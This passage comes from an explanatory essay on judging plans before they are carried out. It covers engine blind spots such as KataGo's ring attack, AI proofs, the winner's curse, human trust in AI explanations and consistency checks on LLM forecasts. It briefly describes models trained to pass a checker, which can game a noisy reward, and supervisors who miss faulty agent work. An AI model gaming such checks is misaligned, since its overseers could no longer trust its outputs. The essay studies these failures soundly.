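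According to its training site, KataGo has since switched to transformer networks, in the summer of 2026, so the win rates in the table don't apply to the current version. Its strength ratings may also be slightly too high, according to the site, because the networks only play one another. Ranking engines by competition has this weakness because opponents that share a blind spot will not expose it.

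The risk is small for someone checking a reason from an ordinary game, since players had used KataGo for about three years without discovering the ring attack. The risk is greater when someone keeps adjusting reasons until they pass the engine's check, as happens when a language model is rewarded in training for passing it. The attacker found KataGo's blind spot through this kind of repeated trial. However, Wang and colleagues tested moves, not explanations, and they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

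### An evaluation assumes good play afterwards

An engine's evaluation can be right and still be a poor guide for the person who has to play on, because that person may not play as well as the engine. Stockfish's evaluation is based on both sides finding their best moves, and KataGo's network is trained to predict who wins when KataGo plays itself.

Suppose an engine rates one move at +150 and another at +80. After the first, the player has to find the only correct move on each of the next five turns, with an 80% chance of finding it each time. The chance of finding all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. After the second, almost any sensible move keeps the advantage, and the player goes wrong on only 3% of turns. The chance of keeping the advantage for five turns is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. A coach who recommends the second move "because it is easier to play" gives a good reason, although the engine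 rates the first higher.

An engine playout would miss this, because the engine would find all five moves. A better test would have players of similar strength continue from both positions many times, as Cui and colleagues did when they gave puzzles to students. The result would then depend on the players, so a reason could be good for a club player and bad for a grandmaster.

KataGo's losses partly fit the same pattern. For much of a game against the attacker, a careful amateur could probably have taken over KataGo's stones and won, so the confident evaluation may have been correct for the position but a poor prediction of how KataGo would go on to play. Real plans can have the same problem. A traffic charge that shortens journeys only if the bus company adds every extra service on time may look better on paper than one that still works when services are delayed.

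### Proofs that few people understand

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check whether each line of a formal proof follows logically from earlier lines. A theorem that passes is true unless the checker has a fault or someone wrote down the statement incorrectly, so the check is closer to a tablebase than to Stockfish's estimate. But a mathematician can follow every line and still not see why the theorem holds, or which step would help with another problem.

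Until recently this gap mattered less, because anyone who solved a hard problem had usually understood something new in the process. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that a proof both gives the highest degree of certainty and imparts understanding. In 2026, AI systems began to solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, so mathematicians could now be certain that a result was true well before they understood why.

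*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) is a protest by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists accept that AI can solve such problems, but they object that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, mathematicians would discuss and simplify a solution for years until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists say that AI companies often announce results in a rush, without writing them up properly or picking out the new ideas. They fear that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could harm the field.

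Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already accept proofs that no individual can fully absorb. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures, takes up thousands of pages written over decades. It may take a whole community to interpret what an AI system produces, as it does with human work.

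Both sides value understanding, but they disagree about whether it will follow if the proofs come first. Nguyen's example shows that understanding can be spread over many people. But the people who wrote those thousands of pages had worked through their own parts, so there was someone to ask about each part. With a proof from an AI system, there may be no such person, and mathematicians have to choose to spend time working through it. They will have less time for each proof as the number of proofs grows.

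STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now checks authors' understanding separately by requiring a video with every paper submitted for 2027. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that authors can use AI tools to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

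STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20-to-30-minute talk in which an author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. The video cannot supply a missing proof or correct an error, so the paper has to be complete and correct without it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, even if its proof is correct.

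The organisers describe the new rules as an experiment. An obvious weakness is that viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions, and an author could rehearse a script that a language model wrote. A fluent talk is better evidence than a fluent text because experts can notice when a speaker is vague about the hard step, but it is still the same kind of evidence. Asking the speaker live what happens if one assumption is dropped would come closer to a counterfactual test.

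### What a verdict can rule out

Engines and proof assistants are most useful for finding faults. If a player says that a sacrifice works because the enemy king has no escape, a single escape route refutes the claim, and Stockfish will usually find it in less than a second. A proof assistant likewise rejects a proof at the first step that doesn't follow. This saves a lot of work for anyone faced with many confident explanations.

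Good reasons for a plan have to come from somewhere other than the engine's verdict. A language model proposed 100 motifs for BinProp. If none of them had been any good, Stockfish's scores could have shown this but could not have supplied a better motif.

In the brief style, GPT-4.1-mini solved 16 of Parfenova's 200 puzzles. A checker with the list of solutions could immediately reject its moves in the other 184, along with any claim that those moves were best. The checker would still have to read the explanation for each of the 16 correct moves to find out whether it was any good.

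## What happens to explanations when a plan is judged before anyone carries it out?

Until its traffic charge begins, the council can only compare proposals on paper. Several consultants, or several runs of a language model, may each supply a plan with reasons, and the council will probably choose the one that looks best. The less reliable its judgement, the more this choice favours plans the council overrates.

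### Choosing the plan that looks best

Suppose that each plan has a true quality, and that a judge's score for the plan equals this quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of plans lie between −1 and +1. The error has a standard deviation of s. The judge picks the highest-scoring of 16 plans.

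The error adds to the spread of the scores, so their standard deviation is √(1 + s²). The highest of 16 values from a bell curve lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. Only a share 1/(1 + s²) of the winner's score comes, on average, from its quality. This gives:

- winner's expected score = 1.766 × √(1 + s²)
- winner's expected quality = 1.766 / √(1 + s²)

| Size of the judge's error (s) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Overstatement |
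|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.84 | 1.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

A judge with an error of 0.3 chooses almost as well as a perfect one. A player who lets a strong engine choose among 16 moves is roughly in this position, though the 0.3 is only illustrative. A judge with an error of 2 still does better than picking at random, which gives an expected quality of 0. But four fifths of the winner's score is error, so a council that trusts the score will get a much worse plan than it expects.

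Asking for more plans widens the gap between the chosen plan's expected score and its expected quality. With an error of 2, the highest-scoring of 100 plans has an expected quality of 1.12, up from 0.79 with fewer plans, but its expected score is 5.61. A persuasive explanation can also add to the error by raising a plan's score without changing its quality.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. They compared the final test score with performance on 600 other questions they had set aside. The test score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

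After the first round, between 4% and 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. A harmful change can pass a noisy test. Suppose a change lowers performance by one point, and the test's error has a standard deviation of one point. The change will pass about 16% of the time, and when it does, the test will show an average improvement of half a point.

For the 16 plans, choosing by score works better than the table suggests if people who plan well also write well, because a persuasive text is then partly a sign of quality, and it works worse if people put the most effort into defending their weakest plans. The arithmetic also assumes that the errors average 0 for every source of plans. If one source writes more persuasively than the others, its plans will win too often. The errors are also assumed to follow a bell curve, which makes huge errors very rare. If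 a few plans are wildly overrated, comparing more plans mostly raises the chance that one of them wins.

### Training on approval

Many language models learn partly from approval, which has the same effect. People compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and training then makes answers with a high predicted reward more likely, whether the reward comes from quality or from error. A council that picks one plan doesn't change its consultants, but training changes the model that writes the plans, so its next plans will contain more of whatever won approval without being useful.

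A reward model can also become less accurate as the selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers the simplest case, in which a program generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. This goes wrong if the reward model is accurate only on typical answers, because an answer that scores higher than many others may well be atypical. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model's estimate is uncertain. Another remedy is to collect people's feedback after they have seen the result.

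### Research ideas before and after the experiment

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) examines how much judgements of a plan change once someone carries it out. The plans were ideas for research on language models, which experts had rated in an earlier study. Researchers wrote some of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, generated the others. All of the ideas concerned new ways of prompting a model and had to be testable by a researcher within three months.

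In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out an idea assigned at random from topics they had chosen. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each submitted code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the projects from 1 to 10.

| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
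|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiment, "effectiveness" meant how well reviewers expected the idea to work. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead, but none of the final differences is significant when each idea counts once. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but not whether the human ideas were better.

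The researchers were assigned ideas at random, so the fall in scores did not come from selecting the highest-scoring ideas. Reviewers had overrated the AI ideas by almost 1.9 points on average for effectiveness, while their average for the human ideas was about right. A funder who chose among all the ideas by expected effectiveness would have picked too many AI ideas.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that the success of an AI idea was "pretty hard to predict". After the experiments, they could see whether the method had beaten simpler ones. They also noticed problems they could in principle have found in the proposal, such as heavy computing requirements or missing comparisons with earlier work.

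Changes to the ideas explain little of the fall. The researchers changed about three details per project, such as the dataset, and kept the central method. In six projects based on AI ideas, they replaced expensive human evaluation with automatic evaluation. In one of these proposals, native speakers of several languages were to judge a model's answers, which reviewers had found especially exciting. When Si and colleagues left out all six projects, the AI ideas still fell significantly further than the human ones.

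The early scores were also poor at separating good ideas from bad ones within each group. Most correlated only weakly with the final scores, and the correlation for AI ideas' excitement scores was moderately negative.

### Ideas from newer models

Models have improved a lot since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap may have changed. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that automatically carries out ideas from Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. One task was to improve a method for training a small model in mathematics. The original method gave 48.0% accuracy, and the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 60.4%. When the model could see the results of earlier ideas before proposing new ones, it reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course. On a second task, the models cut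 the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

Nobody rated these ideas in advance, so the results can't show whether there is now a smaller gap between how promising ideas look and how well they work. Feedback did help on the second task, where GPT-5 found better ideas when it learned from earlier results than when it proposed the same number of ideas without them.

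*rTaste* (2026) directly tested how well models judge experiments before anyone runs them. Six leading models each read a recent research paper, proposed small experiments, forecast whether each result would pass a threshold, and ranked the proposals. A separate program then attempted every experiment. Other models audited the proposals and often judged them sound, valuable and new. But the proposing models' own reading and searching did not make their forecasts or rankings measurably better than those of a judge that had read only the paper and the proposals. The study has no human baseline and ran each condition only once.

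A judge can even prefer an untried plan to one that has already survived a test. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, gave a judge 26 pairs of research ideas, each containing the version that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite, without saying which was which. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. With so few pairs, the preferences are not statistically significant, but they show that a polished text can outscore an idea that researchers have already revised in light of results.

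Getting a second opinion from an AI model may not solve the problem. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared scientists' ratings of hypotheses with ratings from three AI models released in 2025. The correlation was never above 0.35, and the models gave almost everything an acceptable score. Newer models do better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. The experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated at 0.59 with theirs.

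The correlation between judges measures how much they agree, and they can agree while being wrong. If two experts made independent errors of equal size, a correlation of 0.57 would mean an error of about 0.87 on the scale used for the 16 plans, and the winner's expected quality would be a respectable 1.33. But experts who read the same confident proposal may overrate it for the same reasons. Such shared errors raise the correlation, so the true error would be larger than 0.87. In *InsightPro*, experts and models alike agreed least on soundness, the quality that matters most for whether a plan will work.

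### Plans that people prefer and plans that help

Research ideas take months to test, so studies of them are small. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) used tasks that take at most three minutes. They built an interface called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 mathematics and trivia questions using step-by-step plans. Language models from 2024 had written two plans for each question.

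Before starting, users saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help more. The program then gave them one of the two at random and showed the plan's steps one at a time. Users had a calculator for the mathematics and a web search for the trivia. The study recorded 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. A plan counted as more helpful if people using it answered faster and were correct more often, after a statistical correction for differences in skill.

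Balepur and colleagues then checked how often various signals picked out the more helpful plan. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Signal | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan that most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan that GPT-4o preferred | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plans that six reward models preferred | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| The plan with which GPT-4o itself did better | 57.3% | 62.7% |

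No signal reached 63%. Users did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had preferred, so the results don't support the idea that each user chose the plan that suited them personally.

These percentages probably understate how well people can judge plans. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so chance sometimes decided which of two similar plans counted as more helpful, and even a perfect judge would have scored well below 100%. The researchers had also checked the plans by hand, so users rarely had to tell a good plan from a hopeless one. Still, if people were good at predicting which plans would help them, their choices should have beaten guessing by more than a few points.

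Users preferred shorter plans, and for trivia they also liked plans that repeated words from the question. The models also favoured repeated words, but for trivia they preferred plans with more steps. Most of these features did not predict which plan helped, though shorter plans did help with trivia.

In 129 cases, most users preferred the less helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues read all of these and describe three patterns:

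- **The flaw appeared only in use.** One question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. The preferred plan told users to find this with a single search, but when one user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who used it got the answer right.
- **The wording was attractive.** For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton, one plan asked for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second wording. It sent five of them to the page for *John Carter*, and only 67% answered correctly, compared with 100% for the plainer plan.
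- **The method was familiar.** A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots per game, and the question asks how many three-point shots she averages. Most users preferred to work with the totals and divide by the number of games at the end. The other plan first works out 345 / 15 = 23 points per game, subtracts 4 and 10, and divides the remaining 9 by 3. Both methods give 3, but only 30% of users got there with the familiar one, while everyone succeeded with the other.

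The reasons for these preferences are the researchers' interpretation, since users didn't explain their choices. But the basketball question shows why checking each step of a plan for errors isn't enough. In a separate sample of 100 failed attempts, most failures happened when a person or model carried out a correct step badly.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

An explanation is useful to a judge if it helps them accept right advice and reject wrong advice. A merely persuasive explanation makes people accept more of both. To tell useful explanations from persuasive ones, an experiment has to include wrong advice and count the responses to right and wrong advice separately.

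In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw a written explanation of the advice. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

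Overall accuracy therefore rose from 62.4% to 65.4%. The gain came from people following a system that was usually right. If the system had been right about only a quarter of the cars and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have lowered accuracy slightly, from 47.5% to 46.9%. For a real plan, it's possible that nobody knows how often the adviser is right.

The experiment also tested whether seeing more of the system's working would help. The system assessed each car twice, once from its photographs and once from its specifications, and some participants could see both assessments. When the two agreed, showing them made participants more likely to follow correct advice but less likely to override wrong advice, which they did 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. When the two disagreed, showing them made no difference. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments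 agreed, so agreement was not evidence of accuracy in this experiment. A council that receives two matching reports from the same language model could also wrongly treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Explanations that argue both sides may work better. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. A "reasoning trace" is the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

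| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that both reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments, since people accepted wrong answers as often with a trace as with no explanation. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. But each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so even the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance.

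People accepted more answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful, but they judged those answers less accurately. They accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful.

Experiments with whole plans have had similar results. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people plans that an AI agent had written for everyday tasks such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three of the six plans were good and three were flawed. People's trust matched the plan's quality in 75% to 97% of cases for the good plans, but in only 3% to 27% for the flawed ones. People who trusted nine plans in ten without reading them would produce similar figures. Letting people edit the plans improved the worst one but made all three good ones worse.

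Software developers seem to take the same shortcut. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident when they missed these faults. Many ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

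Asking reviewers to think harder has had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had to consider what would change if a key step were different. The first group accepted fewer faulty plans than the second, but neither differed significantly from people who had no prompt. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants found the question about changes more helpful.

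Explanations seem most useful when they lead people to evidence they can check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people relied mainly on the evidence behind an AI system's answer, whether or not they had an explanation. They found explanations useful as signs of where the system might be unreliable. But while a fact-checker can read the source to see whether it supports the claim, no document can yet show the effects of a traffic charge that hasn't been introduced.

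### When advance judgement works

Experts can judge some plans accurately before anyone carries them out. Kahneman and Klein, who described the nurses who noticed infections early, argue that such intuition can develop only if the situation contains regular signs of what will happen and the expert has practised with quick, clear feedback. A nurse who suspects an infection soon gets a blood test back. A traffic engineer who retimes a junction can watch the queues the same day, and after hundreds of junctions may be able to reject a bad timing plan at a glance.

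In several of the experiments, knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than the explanation. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time without an explanation. People who said they couldn't solve it were right 46.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Among the people judging used cars, those who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice.

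Records of past results can help models in a similar way because they contain actual outcomes, which an argument for a new idea cannot provide, however eloquent. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models predicted the effects of changes to a program more accurately when they had records of past experiments. When models had to choose the better of two research ideas, the most successful had been trained on the outcomes of earlier ideas.

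None of these experiments compares experts who get fast feedback with those who get slow feedback, so the evidence that speed matters is indirect. But the failures occurred where feedback was slow or incomplete. Reviewers of research ideas usually learn only what happened to the ideas that someone pursued, often months later, and they look for novelty, which makes past cases less useful as a guide. Planorama's users got quick feedback on the plan they had followed but never saw how they would have done with the other one.

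The council can use this when it chooses reviewers. Someone who has planned bus timetables for years can probably tell whether the extra services are realistic, because they see every morning which buses run late. Very few people have introduced a traffic charge more than once, so a reviewer's confidence that drivers will switch to buses deserves much less weight, even if the same person is right about the timetable.

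## What can consistency checks show when nobody knows the right answer?

A consistency check tests whether several answers from one system can all be true together, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Nobody can know yet whether the council's charge will shorten journeys, but a reviewer can check whether the case for it contradicts itself. If one page of the report predicts 40,000 cars a day and the budget relies on 48,000, at least one of those figures is wrong, whatever drivers eventually do.

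Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave this idea a general form. A rule links a relation P between questions to a relation Q between answers. The rule is valid if the true answers must stand in relation Q whenever the questions stand in relation P, even though nobody knows the true answers. A system f, given the questions x₁, x₂ and so on, is consistent with the rule if:

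P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A single violation proves that at least one of the system's answers is wrong, because the true answers would have satisfied Q.

### A worked case

Suppose a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of surviving its group stage. These forecasts are inconsistent. The team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so its chance of winning can't be higher than its chance of surviving that stage.

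*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes how an opponent could profit from such a mistake. If the forecaster will buy or sell tickets at the stated odds, each paying £100 when its event happens, the opponent can sell the forecaster a ticket on the win for £50 and buy one on the group stage for £40. The forecaster then starts £10 down.

- If the team goes out in the group stage, neither ticket pays, and the forecaster loses £10.
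- If the team wins the tournament, the two payments cancel out, and the forecaster again loses £10.
- If the team survives the group stage but doesn't win, the forecaster also has to pay £100 and loses £110.

A set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss is called a Dutch book. It shows that the forecaster has made an error, but not where. The team may be a favourite with a 90% chance of surviving the group stage, or an outsider with a 5% chance of winning. The Dutch book also sets a minimum for the error. The forecast for winning is 10 percentage points higher than the forecast for surviving the group stage, and it should be no higher, so at least one of them must be off by 5 points or more. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) prove in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that this minimum always equals the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per pound of stake. Here the guaranteed profit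 is £10 on tickets with a total face value of £200, or 5%.

Changing both forecasts to 45% would remove the contradiction, but it might not make both more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, work through a case with the same numbers. If the true chances are 40% for the win and 50% for the group stage, the change improves both forecasts. If they are 30% and 40%, the group-stage forecast was already right, and the change makes it wrong.

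### Chess, forecasts and bail in 2023

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, at a setting that already plays better than people. Leela evaluates positions on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Chess provides several exact rules for checking these evaluations. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. Swapping the two sides' positions also makes no difference, and playing the only legal move can't change who should win. Playing the engine's recommended move should leave its evaluation almost unchanged.

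| Check | Positions | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The 0.09% amounts to about 180 boards. The researchers generated these boards at random and counted the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary games. But some failures came from real games. In one master-level position, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, the estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force mate.

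When Leela searched eight times as much, failures on recommended moves fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the inconsistency. A program that deliberately looked for failures, by repeatedly altering the boards with the worst inconsistencies, found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies as random sampling did. Leela has changed since 2023, so its current failure rates may be lower.

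The second test used forecasts by two OpenAI models of the time. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation. For a question and its opposite, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
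| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Probabilities of two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Under Bayes' rule, the chance of B times the chance of A given B must equal the chance of A times the chance of B given A. GPT-4 was hardly better than its predecessor at satisfying this rule, although it had improved greatly on the simpler checks.

For the third test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. They then made each record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Lawyers can agree that an extra crime shouldn't help a suspect get bail, even if they disagree about who deserves it.

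### How current models do

Newer models pass most of the simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) ran checks such as whether models wrongly thought bitcoin more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000, and most models did very well. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to almost exactly 100%. But this depends on how the questions are asked. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 search the news separately for each question, the sum of its forecasts for an event and its opposite was typically about 22 points away from 100%.

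A harder check compares a direct estimate with one built up from parts. Suppose a model's direct estimate for the council is a 70% chance that the charge will shorten journeys. In response to separate questions, it gives a 60% chance that the extra buses will run on time, an 80% chance of shorter journeys if they do, and a 30% chance if they don't. Together, these answers imply a 60% chance of shorter journeys (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60), which conflicts with the direct estimate of 70%.

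In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this check on seven current models, using invented evidence such as inspection logs and reports from sources that varied in how careful they were. The two routes differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models did much worse when the evidence was in words and the event depended on several linked claims. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average gap in those cases was comparable to the gap between 50% and 65%, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 it was comparable to the gap between 50% and 69%.

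A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning that the direct answer may be far off. Depending on the model, direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when the two routes clearly disagreed as when they nearly agreed. Part of this is arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Which estimate was closer depended on the model. When the routes clearly disagreed, the estimate built from parts was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

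Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chances of various changes in share prices. The contradictions in each model's answers implied a minimum error, which averaged 0.2 percentage points for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the request mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. When it answered all 14 questions about a share together, the contradictions almost disappeared. A checker should therefore ask each question in a new conversation. A report that a model writes in one go may be more consistent than the model's separate answers.

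### Does consistency make forecasts more accurate?

Across those 15 models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But removing contradictions doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks. The adjusted forecasts did better on those checks, but not reliably better on other checks or against real outcomes.

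Yuan and colleagues got a similar result when they asked a language model without special training to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts. The model removed every contradiction but increased the forecasting error by 4%. They then trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts using past outcomes and the reasoning behind each forecast. This cut the error by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%. The stated reasons apparently helped the model decide which conflicting forecasts to trust, which is a practical argument for asking for reasons even when nobody can check them directly.

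### Checking the case for a plan

The council can look for contradictions in its own report by estimating the same quantity in different ways. Suppose 50,000 cars enter the centre each day, and the report predicts that a £5 charge will cut this by a fifth, to 40,000. Over 250 charging days, the charge would raise 40,000 × £5 × 250 = £50 million. If the budget expects £60 million, it needs 48,000 paying cars a day, a fall of only 4%. Unless fines make up the difference, the traffic forecast and the budget can't both be right.

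Reversing the goal tests whether a reason affects the recommendation. The council could ask its adviser, or a language model, for a plan to bring more cars into the centre. "Drivers will switch to buses" was a reason for the charge and should now be a reason against it. If the adviser recommends the charge again and gives the same reason, that reason probably had little effect on the recommendation.

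Another test is to strengthen a premise, as in the bail experiment. If the council doubles the number of extra buses and changes nothing else, the adviser shouldn't predict that fewer drivers will switch. The effect on journey times is less clear, because more buses may slow the traffic around them. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that always hold, so that every violation is a real error. Looser rules can uncover more problems, but someone has to look into each violation. Most rules about how people will respond to a plan are loose, so breaking one is a reason to question the adviser but doesn't prove a mistake.

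Forecasts that affect their own outcome are a further difficulty. If drivers believe that the council will soon drop the charge, they may keep driving as before, and the charge may fail and be dropped. If they believe it is permanent, they may sell their cars, and the charge may succeed and stay. Either forecast could come true if people believed it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't allow for this.

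### Consistent but false

A false account can pass every consistency check. An engine that rated every chess position as exactly level would pass all four of the tests that Leela sometimes failed. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

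Suppose the council's consultant builds a spreadsheet that assumes one driver in five will switch to the bus, and calculates the traffic, the income and the number of bus passengers from that figure. The results will agree with each other, but if only one driver in 25 switches, they will all be wrong. Agreement is better evidence when the estimates come from separate sources, such as a survey of local drivers and the income from charges in other cities.

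Passing also means less when the author knows the checks in advance. A consultant can correct the budget before the council compares it with the traffic forecast. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several studies in which training made language models' probabilities more consistent. Improving consistency on one check may not improve it on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the check on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

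### Experts who predict one another

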